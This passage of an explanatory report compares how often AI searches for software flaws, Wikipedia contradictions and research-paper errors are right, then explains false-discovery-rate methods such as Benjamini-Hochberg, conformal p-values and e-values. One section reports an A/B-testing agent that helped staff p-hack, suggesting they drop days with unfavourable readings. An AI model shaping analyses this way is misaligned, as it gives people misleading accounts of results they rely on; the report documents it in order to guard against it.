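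### What Anthropic's 94.2% measures

Anthropic's own tally covers far more software. By 2 November 2026, the company had reported flaws in 680 projects, and outside firms had judged 94.2% of the candidate flaws they reviewed to be real.

Six security firms try to reproduce each problem, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write the report for the maintainer. Their count of real flaws includes duplicates and "won't fix" cases, which the maintainer is unlikely to act on. A "won't fix" bug may, for example, involve a kind of attack that the project doesn't try to prevent, or be in code that an attacker can't normally reach. Anthropic counts these cases because it doesn't learn what a maintainer will fix until the maintainer has received the report.

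Under that definition, many of curl's 36 "just bugs" would probably have counted as real. That makes the 94.2% comparable to the 91% of OSS-Scanner findings in which curl's maintainers saw a genuine problem. The gap between 94.2% and 11% is mostly because the 11% counts only security flaws worth an announcement, so a maintainer can't expect nineteen out of twenty reports to meet that standard.

Precision may well be lower among the 31,590 candidates that the firms have not reviewed. Anthropic prioritizes the most severe flaws, and many of those are memory errors that visibly crash a program, so they are easier to confirm than subtle mistakes in permissions. Finding out would require reviewing a random sample of the remaining candidates.

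Anthropic treats the number of confirmed flaws as only one indication of impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slow to grow. It accepts that reviewers may have misjudged some findings. It also warns that the 3,225 findings it sent straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unreviewed findings, may include false alarms. Only 1,862 reports had gone out after a firm's review, compared with 6,009 confirmed flaws. Some of the remaining flaws are duplicates, and nobody has had time to report others.

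VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data and tools for prioritizing flaws, criticized an earlier version of these figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). The article examined the public ledger for Project Glasswing, the programme under which Anthropic first shared Mythos. The tally was then 26,153 candidates, and 91.4% of those reviewed were reported to be real. The ledger listed 202 fixed flaws but 247 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates. Garrity cited this and the Mythos scan of curl as reasons to doubt the 91.4% figure.

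The comparison of fixed and withdrawn entries is weak evidence. Anthropic withdraws an entry when someone retracts the finding, when the flaw was already known, or when an edit to its details creates a new entry, so a withdrawn entry can describe a real flaw. Fixes also lag behind reports by months. The curl scan is better evidence because the maintainers judged the findings, but it produced only five findings, in unusually well-tested code.

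Garrity's concerns about duplicates and delay were better supported. The ledger already contained 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them, and Garrity expected the problem to grow as unreported findings aged. The duplicates that Anthropic removed from its totals in November also support these concerns. A set of findings can have a high rate of "real" flaws and still contain many duplicates, each of which takes a maintainer's time.

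Both companies have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells the model, and customers pay VulnCheck to tell them which flaws to ignore. But Garrity's counts come from Anthropic's published ledger, so others can check them.

### Severity ratings that run too high

Garrity also compared severity ratings. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, the top two levels, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers therefore gave a lower rating to at least 44% of the findings that Claude had rated critical or high.

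Some of that gap would appear even if Claude's ratings were right on average, because Anthropic deals first with the flaws that look most severe. Maintainers therefore tend to see and correct ratings that Claude set too high, while flaws it rated too low remain in the backlog, where nobody compares the ratings. The sample also excludes maintainers who gave no rating. Even so, 40 percentage points is a large difference to attribute to selection alone.

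Curl's experience is similar. Over the past few years, the project could quickly place more than 90% of submissions below high severity. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that it is "basically unheard of" for a reporter to understate a problem. The bounty once gave people a reason to exaggerate. But OSS-Scanner had no bounty to win and rated nearly all of its 45 findings low, and curl still decided that 40 of them were not security flaws. Maintainers may lose more time to bugs reported as minor security flaws than to exaggeration at the top of the scale, because far more findings fall at the bottom.

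Severity is hard to judge from code alone because it also depends on who uses a function, whether an attacker can reach it, and what the project has told users to handle themselves. Stenberg describes AI models that combine curl's options in sequences no real application is likely to use. The resulting bugs are real and reproducible, but fixing them protects nobody. Stenberg says human reporters are also bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability. Garrity suspects that Claude was making a generic judgment and might do better with instructions from a specialist in rating severity.

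A project can't simply dismiss trivial reports. If the curl project refuses a catalogue entry for a real flaw, the reporter can appeal and another body can issue one. Curl therefore made reports of low and medium severity public in October, hoping outsiders would help judge them.

Inflated ratings also make it harder to decide what to read first. When Claude rates nine findings in ten as critical or high, the rating does little to separate them, and the reviewer needs another way to choose. If every rating were just one level too high, the findings would still be in the right order.

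### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Document searches raise the same problem of what to count, but there is usually no program to run as a test. CLAIRE, the Wikipedia agent built by Semnani and colleagues, was correct on 52% of the facts it flagged.

CLAIRE shows an editor the suspect claim next to the conflicting passages it has retrieved, but does not correct anything itself. The editor decides whether one passage is wrong or whether both are true in different senses. For instance, two articles may give different populations for a city because one counts the suburbs.

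The researchers tested this arrangement with experienced Wikipedia editors, who found 64.7% more inconsistencies with CLAIRE than without it in the same amount of time. 87.5% of the editors also said they felt more confident. The first result is stronger evidence, because people can feel more confident without being more accurate. A tool that is wrong about half the time can evidently still help when editors can see the evidence on the screen and quickly dismiss false alarms.

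Semnani and colleagues also used CLAIRE and human judges to build a test set of real Wikipedia inconsistencies, on which they compared fully automatic systems. The best had an AUROC of 75.1%, where guessing would score 50%. This means that, given one contradictory fact and one consistent fact chosen at random, it rated the consistent one as more suspicious about one time in four. That is too often for it to edit an encyclopedia without supervision.

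Such errors also spread to other collections. The researchers found that Wikipedia inconsistencies affect 7.3% of the examples in FEVEROUS, a collection for testing automatic fact-checkers, and 4.0% of those in AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. A system that answers such an example correctly may be marked wrong.

### Mistakes in research papers

Searches of research papers have produced both very low and fairly high precision. The low figure comes from *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), in which Son, Hong and colleagues introduced a test called SPOT. They gave AI models 83 published papers containing 91 known errors, each of which had led to a correction or retraction, and asked the models to find them. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%. Most other models scored close to zero. Across eight runs, the models rarely found the same error twice.

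Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but SPOT's scoring method still matters. Precision is measured by comparing a model's reports with a list of known errors, so a real mistake missing from the list lowers precision just as an invented one does. The papers average about 1.1 listed errors each, so a perfect checker that reported six real mistakes per paper, including every listed one, would have a measured precision of only about 18%.

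Bianchi and colleagues evaluated their GPT-5 checker differently, by having human experts directly judge a sample of the mistakes it reported, whether or not anyone had noticed them before. The 83.2% given earlier comes from those judgments. The checker could also propose a correct fix for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified, which saves work for an author who accepts the report.

The checker reported an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. At ICLR, another leading AI conference, the average rose from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025. If 83.2% of the reported mistakes are real, the 2025 NeurIPS average drops to about 4.9. The rise could mean that authors have become more careless, or that papers now contain more formulas and tables, which would give a checker more to find.

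The difference between 6.1% and 83.2% therefore overstates how much AI improved between the two studies. GPT-5 is a stronger model than o3, and a second pass removed some of its errors, but the checker's task was also easier because any objective slip counted. Its precision was only 27% for substantive mistakes alone, which are closer to the errors in SPOT.

### Why the precision figures differ so much

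| Search | What counted as real | Who or what judged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reviewed candidates | The flaw exists, including duplicates and "won't fix" cases | Outside security firms | 94.2% |
| OSS-Scanner on curl | Any real bug | curl's maintainers | 91% |
| GPT-5 paper checker | Any objective mistake | Human experts | 83.2% |
| CLAIRE on Wikipedia | A contradiction with another fact | Human judges | 52% |
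| GPT-5 paper checker | A substantive mistake | Human experts | 27% |
| Mythos on curl | A security flaw | curl's maintainers | 20% (1 of 5) |
| OSS-Scanner on curl | A security flaw | curl's maintainers | 11% |
| o3 on SPOT | A match with a listed error | Comparison with the list | 6.1% |

The table lists two of these searches twice, under a looser and a stricter definition. With the same AI and the same findings, the stricter definition lowers OSS-Scanner's figure from 91% to 11% and the paper checker's from 83.2% to 27%. The table's differences between models are less well established than this effect, because the other rows also differ in their material and judges.

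Part of the rest comes from how common real problems are. An AI paper contains several small mistakes on average, so a checker that looks for any mistake will find a real one in almost every paper. Only about one Wikipedia fact in 30 is known to contradict another. CLAIRE wrongly flagged 21 of the 677 facts that people did not confirm as contradictory, a false-alarm rate of about 3%. In a collection where one fact in ten was contradictory, the same rate would give a precision of about 78% if CLAIRE caught every contradiction. Reviewers would see far fewer false alarms for each real problem, even though the agent would be no better.

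Earlier searches lower the prevalence of flaws for later ones. Suppose a program has 50 flaws, and a first tool finds 40 of them and raises 10 false alarms. Its precision is 80%. The developers fix the 40. If a second tool then finds five of the remaining ten and also raises 10 false alarms, its precision is 33%, even though it found flaws that the first tool had missed. Curl had undergone years of human audits, automated testing and AI scans before Mythos searched it. The Mythos report rated the chance of finding anything in the most heavily used code as low, and Mythos found nothing there. Anthropic's 680 projects include many that nobody has examined as closely, and a first AI search of one of those should have higher precision than another search of curl.

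It also matters how easily a reviewer can test a claim. A reviewer can run a reproducer, and can check a miscalculated table in a paper almost as easily by redoing the sum. Resolving a conflict between two sentences in an encyclopedia may require consulting the original sources. Every one of OSS-Scanner's 45 findings had a reproducer, which helps to explain why 41 were real problems, but no reproducer could show whether curl should regard those problems as security flaws.

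People make that last decision, and their reasons differ. The security firms work for Anthropic and see the flaw, but they don't have to deal with the consequences of announcing it. Curl's maintainers know how people use their software, but every flaw they confirm requires an advisory, a catalogue entry and patches for older releases. Stenberg has said he intends to reject more reports of flaws that harm no real user. That may well be the right policy, but it also changes what the share of confirmed reports measures. Curl's share fell from 15–16% in the spring to 11% for the November scan, but the project raised its standard in between, so nobody can tell from those two figures whether the searches became less precise. To find out, the maintainers would have to judge a sample of the spring reports again by the new standard.

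## Controlling the false discovery rate in a fixed batch of candidates

The precision figures so far came from people checking findings after a search reported them. Statistical methods can instead limit the share of false alarms in advance, by setting how strong the evidence for a candidate must be before it becomes a finding. The methods in this section need a fixed batch of candidates, so the agent finishes searching and every candidate gets a measure of evidence before a rule picks the findings.

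The usual measure is the p-value, the probability of evidence at least this strong if nothing is wrong. Suppose 1% of correct expense claims are for £2,000 or more. A claim for exactly £2,000 then has a p-value of 0.01 as evidence of an error. The chance that the claim is correct also depends on how common errors are, so it need not be 1%.

### Why a fixed threshold fails

A test that flags anything with a p-value of 0.05 or less wrongly flags 5% of sound items. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, calculates that an automated system running 20 independent tests of sound items has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one false alarm. With 100 tests, the chance is over 99%. In the paper's simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, some of them true effects, the fixed threshold produced a false discovery rate of 41%.

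The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 10 candidates to at most 10%, it flags only those with a p-value of 0.01 or less. This works however the tests are related, because ten chances of 1% can't add up to more than 10%. But with 100,000 candidates the threshold is one in a million, and most real problems will have p-values above it.

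That strictness makes sense when a single false alarm does serious harm, such as wrongly accusing a student of cheating. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) divides a false-alert budget in this way across repeated checks of one document for AI-written text, to limit the chance of any false alert while the document is being read.

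A reviewer with 50 findings to check can tolerate a few false ones. Benjamini and Hochberg proposed limiting the expected share of false alarms among reported findings, rather than the chance of any false alarm at all. One of their examples was screening chemicals for possible drugs, where too many false leads would burden the later confirmatory stage. AI searches also have a screening stage and a confirmatory stage, with human review as the latter.

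### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The procedure takes m candidates and a target FDR, q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value in position i with i × q / m.
3. Find the last position at which the p-value is no larger than this threshold.
4. Report that candidate and every candidate before it. If no p-value passes, report nothing.

Here it is for ten candidates with a target of 10%, so that the threshold rises by 0.01 at each position.

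| Position | P-value | Threshold | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.072 | 0.06 | No |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.07 | No |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.08 | No |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.09 | No |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.10 | No |

The procedure reports five candidates, whereas a plain cut-off of 0.1 would report six and Bonferroni would report two. It reports every candidate up to the last one whose p-value meets its threshold. If the fourth p-value were 0.0405, it would exceed its threshold of 0.04, but the procedure would still report the fourth candidate because the fifth meets its threshold.

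The thresholds come from a rough estimate of the share of reported candidates that are false alarms. If all ten candidates were sound, a cut-off of 0.041 would let through 10 × 0.041 = 0.41 of them on average. Five candidates pass that cut-off, so the estimated share of false alarms is 0.41 / 5, or 8.2%. Raising the cut-off to 0.072 admits one more candidate but increases the estimate to 0.72 / 6, or 12%. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that their procedure reports as many candidates as it can while keeping this estimate at or below q.

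The estimate is deliberately high because it treats every candidate as sound. The FDR is actually at most q times the share of candidates that are sound, so if q is 10% and half the candidates are real problems, the limit is 5%.

The original paper applied the procedure to a trial of a heart-attack treatment with 15 outcomes. At a 5% level, Bonferroni found three significant differences between the treatments, and the new procedure found those three plus a reduction in deaths.

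### What happens when the search gets wider

Suppose the agent searches more files and adds 990 candidates, all with p-values above 0.1. Now m is 1,000, and the threshold rises by only 0.0001 at each position. The best candidate's p-value of 0.001 is above its threshold of 0.0001, and the fifth's p-value of 0.041 is above its threshold of 0.0005. None of the original five survives, although the evidence for them hasn't changed.

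This is because about 41 of 1,000 sound candidates would have p-values of 0.041 or less by chance, so finding five is no sign of a real problem. A real batch would usually contain somewhat more low p-values from sound items than this example does. Those p-values normally spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 99 of the 990 sound items would fall below 0.1, and a fixed cut-off at 0.1 would send them all to the reviewer.

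A larger batch does not always require stronger evidence. If the extra files had contained the same mix of p-values as the first ten candidates, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would report all 500 candidates at or below 0.041, while Bonferroni would report none. Its threshold becomes stricter when real problems are rarer in the new material, which is also when precision falls.

It can therefore help to keep promising material in its own batch. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, note that controlling the FDR separately in several groups also controls it overall, provided the groups are large and none consists only of sound items. A company could treat its security-test transcripts as one batch and its routine transcripts as another. It has to choose the groups before seeing the p-values, because otherwise it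 could group together whatever happened to look suspicious.

The number m must also include every item the agent scored, even those it didn't pass on. Suppose an agent scores 100,000 sound contracts and passes on only the 500 most suspicious. Their p-values will all be about 0.005 or less. With m = 500, the procedure will report all 500, and all of them will be false alarms. With m = 100,000, it would usually report nothing.

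### Candidates that share errors

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests, but the errors in an AI search are rarely independent. An agent that misreads a standard clause will probably misread it in all 300 contracts that contain it.

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the procedure still works under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a higher p-value for any sound candidate must not make high p-values for other candidates less likely. Candidates affected by the same misreading may well meet this condition, but rival explanations may not. For example, if a lease gives two different deposits, "page 2 is wrong" and "page 9 is wrong" are separate candidates, and evidence for one is evidence against the other.

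For any other form of dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. With ten candidates the sum is 2.93, so a 10% target becomes 3.4%, and only one of the five findings above remains. With 100,000 candidates the sum is 12.1, and the 10% target becomes about 0.8%.

In the ten-candidate example, this correction keeps fewer findings than Bonferroni, which also controls the FDR under any dependence. Bonferroni can therefore be the better choice for a small batch with one or two very strong candidates. The correction is often more cautious than necessary, because it is needed in full only for an arrangement of p-values that the paper calls "quite bizarre".

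### Turning a suspicion score into a p-value

An AI agent can usually give each item a suspicion score, say from 0 to 100. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn such scores into p-values by comparing them with the scores of items known to be sound. These items form the calibration set. For a calibration set of n items, the conformal p-value of a candidate is

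p = (1 + number of calibration items that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

Suppose an agent scores 999 sound contracts and then gives a new contract a score of 87. If 11 of the 999 scored 87 or more, the new contract's p-value is 12 / 1,000 = 0.012.

The formula works because a sound contract from the same source is equally likely to land anywhere in the combined ranking of 1,000, so it has a 12 in 1,000 chance of being in the top 12. The p-values are valid however the agent arrives at its scores, but if the scoring method is poor, real problems will not have particularly small p-values.

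All the candidates share one calibration set, so their p-values depend on each other. If the calibration items happen to score high, every candidate's p-value goes up. Bates and colleagues proved that this is the positive kind of dependence, so the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure remains valid. Other methods can fail, such as Fisher's test, which pools all the p-values to check whether anything in a collection is wrong. When there are three times as many candidates as calibration items, the test's chance of a false alarm is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

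Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, adapt the method to a calibration set that contains both sound and faulty items, each labelled. The simplest version of the p-value is based on the number of sound items that score higher than the candidate, but n is the total number of labelled items. A company can then use a random sample of the collection it is searching instead of assembling a set with no faulty items.

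Their test on possible HIV drugs shows that a method can be accurate across all candidates and still be wrong about most of those it picks. Only 3% of the molecules were active. A standard method gave each molecule a set of possible answers, and 90% of these sets contained the right one. Yet about 80% of the molecules it singled out as active were inactive. Most of the sets contained both "active" and "inactive", so they could not be wrong, and the errors were concentrated among the few molecules the method had picked. Raising the 90% to 99% still left more than a third of the picks false. Combining conformal p-values with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure kept the FDR almost exactly at its target.

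The procedure decides how far down the agent's ranked list to go, but it does not improve the ranking. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, make this point about selecting molecules. If the agent scores real problems no higher than sound items, the procedure will usually report nothing.

### How many calibration items a search needs

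With n calibration items, a conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1 / (n + 1), however suspicious the item being tested looks. For 999 calibration items, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

Suppose the batch has 100,000 candidates and the target false discovery rate is 10%. The Benjamini-Hochberg threshold rises by one in a million at each position, so it reaches the p-value floor of 0.001 only at position 1,000. No candidate passes unless at least 1,000 are at the floor or an even larger number are close to it. If the collection contains 200 real problems and the agent ranks all of them above every calibration item, about 100 sound candidates will typically also reach the floor by chance. The procedure then reports nothing, because only about 300 candidates are at the floor.

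Reporting k findings from m candidates requires a calibration set of about m / (k × q) items, where q is the target false discovery rate. The company that searched a million transcripts for 100 violations would need about 100,000 calibration transcripts to report 100 findings at a 10% target. With only 1,000 sound transcripts, it could not measure the very low false-alarm rate this target requires. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) also stress the need for large calibration sets when searching for a few outliers among many candidates, in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*.

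Checking 100,000 transcripts by hand at half an hour each would take 50,000 hours, ten times as long as reviewing every candidate from the original search. But most of the labels don't affect the result, so the company can score a random sample of 100,000, have people check the 1,000 with the highest scores, and treat the rest as sound. That takes 500 hours. Bashari and colleagues use a similar method with a budget of, for example, 50 labels.

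Some collections include items known to be sound without checking. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses 1.77 million English web pages from before capable language models existed, so any page that a detector flags as AI-written is a false alarm. Two detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. A second check is most effective when its errors are independent of the first's, and the old pages made it possible to measure this. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) uses essays from before ChatGPT in the same way. Both detectors it tested rarely flagged these essays as AI-written, but one detector's false alarm rate rose about tenfold with a looser confidence threshold and "mixed" labels also counted. Because none of the old essays were AI-written, they could not be used to measure how many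 AI-written essays the detectors missed.

Few other searches have such a convenient date. No year guarantees that a contract has no conflicting clauses.

### When the calibration items differ from the searched ones

A conformal p-value is valid only if a sound item in the search would score like a sound item in the calibration set. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a study in which seven AI-text detectors judged 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and all seven flagged 18 of them. Those detectors are old, but the problem is general. If the calibration essays all came from native speakers, a sound essay by a non-native speaker could get a very small p-value because of its style.

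Srivastava and Kassetty measured the effect with molecules, changing only the calibration set and keeping the model and test molecules the same. When the calibration molecules resembled the training data instead of the test molecules, the actual FDR was 30.3%, above the 20% target. When they came from the same group as the test molecules, the FDR was consistent with the target.

Adjusting the agent can create the same mismatch. Suppose a team keeps rewriting the agent's prompt until it stops flagging the calibration contracts. Those contracts now score lower than new sound contracts would, so the new ones get p-values that are too small. As Sargsyan points out, no correction for multiple tests can fix a biased p-value. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which choosing between scoring models on the same data makes the FDR exceed its target. The team should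 therefore tune the prompt on one set of contracts and calibrate on another.

### Mislabelled sound items

People who assemble a calibration set will miss some problems in it. Suppose 10 of the 999 "sound" transcripts contain violations that nobody noticed, and the agent gives those 10 the highest scores. A new violation that scores above every truly sound transcript but below five of those 10 gets a p-value of 6 / 1,000 instead of about 1 / 1,000. In a large search, that difference could keep the procedure from flagging it.

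Across nine datasets, Bashari and colleagues found that contaminated calibration data usually made the test too cautious, so it raised fewer false alarms than the target allowed but missed more real problems. Deleting the highest-scoring calibration items without checking them is risky because some are sound, and removing those makes every new item look more suspicious by comparison. Having people label the top items and removing only the confirmed problems recovered many of the missed detections. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) instead adjusts for the probability of each kind of labelling mistake, but users must first know or estimate those probabilities.

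The agent may also overlook the problems that people missed and give them low scores. These hidden problems then make the p-values slightly too small. The formula of Bashari and colleagues implies that if 1% of the calibration items are hidden problems, a 1% false-alarm rate can rise to at most about 1.01%.

### Written claims and stated confidence

A claim such as "these two clauses conflict" has no natural p-value, because there is no experiment to repeat and no obvious way to calculate how often compatible clauses would look this contradictory. Computing a conformal p-value requires replacing the claim with a score and ranking it against the scores of clause pairs known to be compatible. Someone has to collect those pairs, including difficult ones such as an original term and a later amendment.

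A claim about how often something happens is much easier to test than a contradiction in a single contract, because it can be checked on new samples. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that search other models for patterns of behaviour. One of its null hypotheses is that a model asked to summarise a famous novel writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time. If 18 of 50 new summaries exceed 100 words, the p-value is about 0.006. Without a statistical check, the search methods tested in the paper had FDRs between 40% and 95%, because a few striking examples are not enough to establish a pattern.

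The agent's own confidence can't stand in for a p-value, so "95% sure" is not equivalent to a p-value of 0.05. Confidence is meant to be the probability that the problem is real given the evidence, while a p-value is the probability of evidence at least that strong if there is no problem. Even well-calibrated confidence would depend on how common problems were in the collection used to check its calibration.

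Scores from different systems also aren't comparable. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces false-alarm rates for eight AI-text detectors. At the same threshold of 0.95, one detector wrongly flagged 75.3% of human-written texts and another flagged none. Schnell asks whether a verdict of "98% AI-generated" refers to the chance that AI wrote the essay or the share of the text that looks like AI. A confidence figure can still serve as the suspicion score in the conformal formula, which uses only the ranking of the scores.

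### Uses on the output of language models

Most published uses on language models run the method in reverse, to select outputs that people can trust. The null hypothesis is then that an output is bad, and a false discovery is a bad output that is selected. *Conformal Alignment* (2024) selects AI-written chest X-ray reports, counting a report as good if at least 12 of its 14 findings match a radiologist's. *ACS* (2025) describes sending unselected outputs to human experts.

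These tests are small compared with an exhaustive search. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) selected answers from a language model using 400 questions for calibration and 200 for testing, and kept the average share of bad answers among those selected below every target it tried. At that size, a single batch with a 10% target would need only five answers with the smallest possible p-value to select any. The result is encouraging for checking a few hundred answers, but it is little evidence that the method could find four incidents in millions of transcripts.

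Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, use conformal p-values to find questions a model is likely to answer wrongly. They ask each question 20 times and compute several scores, many of which measure how much the answers disagree. They convert each score to a p-value by comparing it with scores from questions the model answers correctly, then combine the p-values using a Benjamini-Hochberg rule with the dependence correction. They use an automatic measure of word overlap to label answers as correct, so some calibration labels are probably wrong. *SConU* (2025) uses a similar combination of p-values to decide when a model should decline to answer.

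Li and colleagues control the false-alarm rate for each question, not the FDR across all flagged questions. They report detection at a 10% false-alarm rate. If wrong answers were rare, most flags at that rate would be false.

Actual error rates can also differ from the target. *A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* (2026) tested two trained detectors of human-written text with an FDR target of 20%. The measured FDR ranged from 16% to 28% across methods and source models. That is much better than no control, but a team that can't tolerate more than 20% should set a lower target and check a sample of the findings.

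### What an average guarantee leaves open

Because the FDR is an average, a rate of 10% could mean that nine batches in ten contain no false alarms and the tenth contains only false alarms. Shared errors make such uneven results more likely. For example, the misread clause in 300 contracts may produce no false alarms one month and 300 the next.

Conformal p-values add another source of error, because chance variation in a calibration set affects everyone who uses it. Suppose the earlier batch of 100,000 candidates contains 1,000 real problems that all outrank the 999 calibration items. On average, about 99 sound candidates also outrank them and get the lowest possible p-value, which makes 9% of the findings false. But the score needed for that p-value depends on one calibration item, the highest-scoring one. In about one calibration set in seven, that item scores low enough to let through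 at least twice as many sound candidates, and about one finding in six or more is false. Searching again with the same calibration set will not average this out.

Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration items, the adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046. A search of 100,000 candidates would then need about 4,600 with that smallest p-value before it could report any.

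Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, take a more direct approach to language models that judge whether answers are correct. They take verdicts already known to be right or wrong and count the errors among those the judge was most certain about. They then choose the loosest certainty threshold that keeps a statistical upper limit on the error rate below the target. If the judge is not certain enough, it searches the web and tries again. If it is still not certain enough, it leaves the case for a person.

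For a 10% target with 95% confidence, this method needs at least 29 accepted calibration verdicts with no errors. Trying many thresholds weakens the guarantee, so Badshah and colleagues also report a version with a Bonferroni correction. The limit applies to the judge's long-run error rate, and the error rate in a small batch can still exceed it. People could apply the same calculation to an AI search, without p-values, by checking a random sample of its findings.

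All these guarantees assume that the results do not influence what gets tested. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also needs every p-value before it can report anything. But a search agent often finds something odd in one file, looks for the same fault elsewhere, and stops when it has found enough. Methods for that kind of search often use e-values, which can accumulate evidence as the agent goes along.

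## Controlling the false discovery rate when an agent chooses what to test

The batch methods don't account for an agent that forms a hypothesis, tests it, changes it if the test fails, and tries again. When the agent writes its report, nobody may know how many tests it ran before the one it presents.

### How hidden tests produce false findings

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 expense claims, 20 from each of 500 hotels, and 1% of them contain an error. It notices a hotel with three errors and tests whether chance could explain them. If errors fall at random, the probability that a hotel chosen in advance has three or more is 0.001, so the result looks like strong evidence against chance. But the probability that at least one of the 500 hotels has three or more is 39%. The agent recorded one test, but in effect it compared 500 hotels and picked the most suspicious one.

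The report leaves out the other 499 comparisons. At a 10% target, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure easily accepts a p-value of 0.001 if the number of tests, m, is 1, but if m is 500, a lone finding would need a p-value of 0.0002 or lower. The agent also used the same 20 claims to suggest the hypothesis and then to confirm it, so the test was bound to look favourable.

P-hacking is trying analyses until one succeeds and reporting only that one. It can happen without intent to deceive, because an analyst who runs a single test may have chosen it after seeing the data. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) argues that AI agents make such selective analysis much easier to do and much harder to detect, since the final report shows only the analysis the agent chose.

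Agents also go along with people who want a particular answer. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff analyse A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. Some staff asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result, or a valid reason to drop an inconvenient date. The agent complied in some sessions, for example by suggesting that staff remove the days with unfavourable readings. The organisation now audits completed sessions for such searches.

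### A log of tests and fresh data

The basic fix is to record every test and to confirm each hypothesis on data that was not used to form it. In the hotel example, the agent could wait for the suspicious hotel's next 20 claims. If two of them contain errors, the p-value is 0.017, which is valid because the agent picked the hotel before seeing those claims.

Fresh data also reduces the number of tests the agent must correct for. If it tests only its five most suspicious hotels on new claims, m is 5 rather than 500, because the new claims did not influence which five it chose. But the data is fresh only the first time the agent uses it. If the agent sees that a hotel failed, narrows its hypothesis to that hotel's weekend claims and tests the same 20 claims again, it is once more using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it.

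An agent that has read the whole collection has no fresh data left for testing what it found. Someone must therefore set part of the collection aside before the search begins, which leaves less evidence for both searching and testing. Patterns in an AI model's behaviour are easier to test, because the model can always produce more outputs.

Scientists often guard against p-hacking with preregistration, publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary preregistration does not protect studies in which a language model does part of the measuring. A researcher could try many models and prompts on existing data and then register the combination that worked. Registering a plan to use the next model before its release prevents this, because nobody can have tried that model yet.

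### E-values as bets

An agent that gathers evidence in stages needs a measure of evidence that stays valid however often it checks the results, and p-values don't have this property. Two independent tests with p-values of 0.2 do not combine into a p-value of 0.04, because when there is no real anomaly, the product of two p-values is that small about 17% of the time. Extending a test because the first result was nearly significant also raises the false-alarm rate.

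An e-value can be understood as the money left after betting £1 against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet must be fair or unfavourable to the bettor, so that the average amount left is at most £1. Ending with a lot of money is evidence that the null hypothesis is false.

For the suspicious hotel, the null hypothesis is that at most 1% of its claims contain an error. Suppose each claim multiplies the agent's money by 10.9 if it contains an error and by 0.9 if it does not. If the error rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 10.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 1, so the bet is fair. An agent that starts with £1 would have 10.9² × 0.9¹⁸, or about £17.80, after twenty new claims with two errors, and 12p after twenty with none.

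The agent can then stake the whole £17.80 on the next 20 claims. If those also contain two errors, it has about £318. Successive e-values can be multiplied because each new bet is fair given everything that came before, so the running product still averages at most £1 if nothing is wrong. The agent may use earlier results to choose its bets, but it must fix each bet before seeing the claims that decide it.

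The agent may also stop at any time. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the money ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the agent continues. An agent that needs £20 and has £17.80 can therefore keep going.

If a test gives only a p-value, the p-value must be converted to an e-value. Madras and colleagues use the formula e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user picks in advance. With κ = 0.5 this is 1 / (2√p), so a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. The conversion works for any valid test but loses evidence. The hotel's p-value of 0.017 becomes an e-value of about 3.9, while the bet designed for the purpose gives 17.8.

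### POPPER: several tests of one hypothesis

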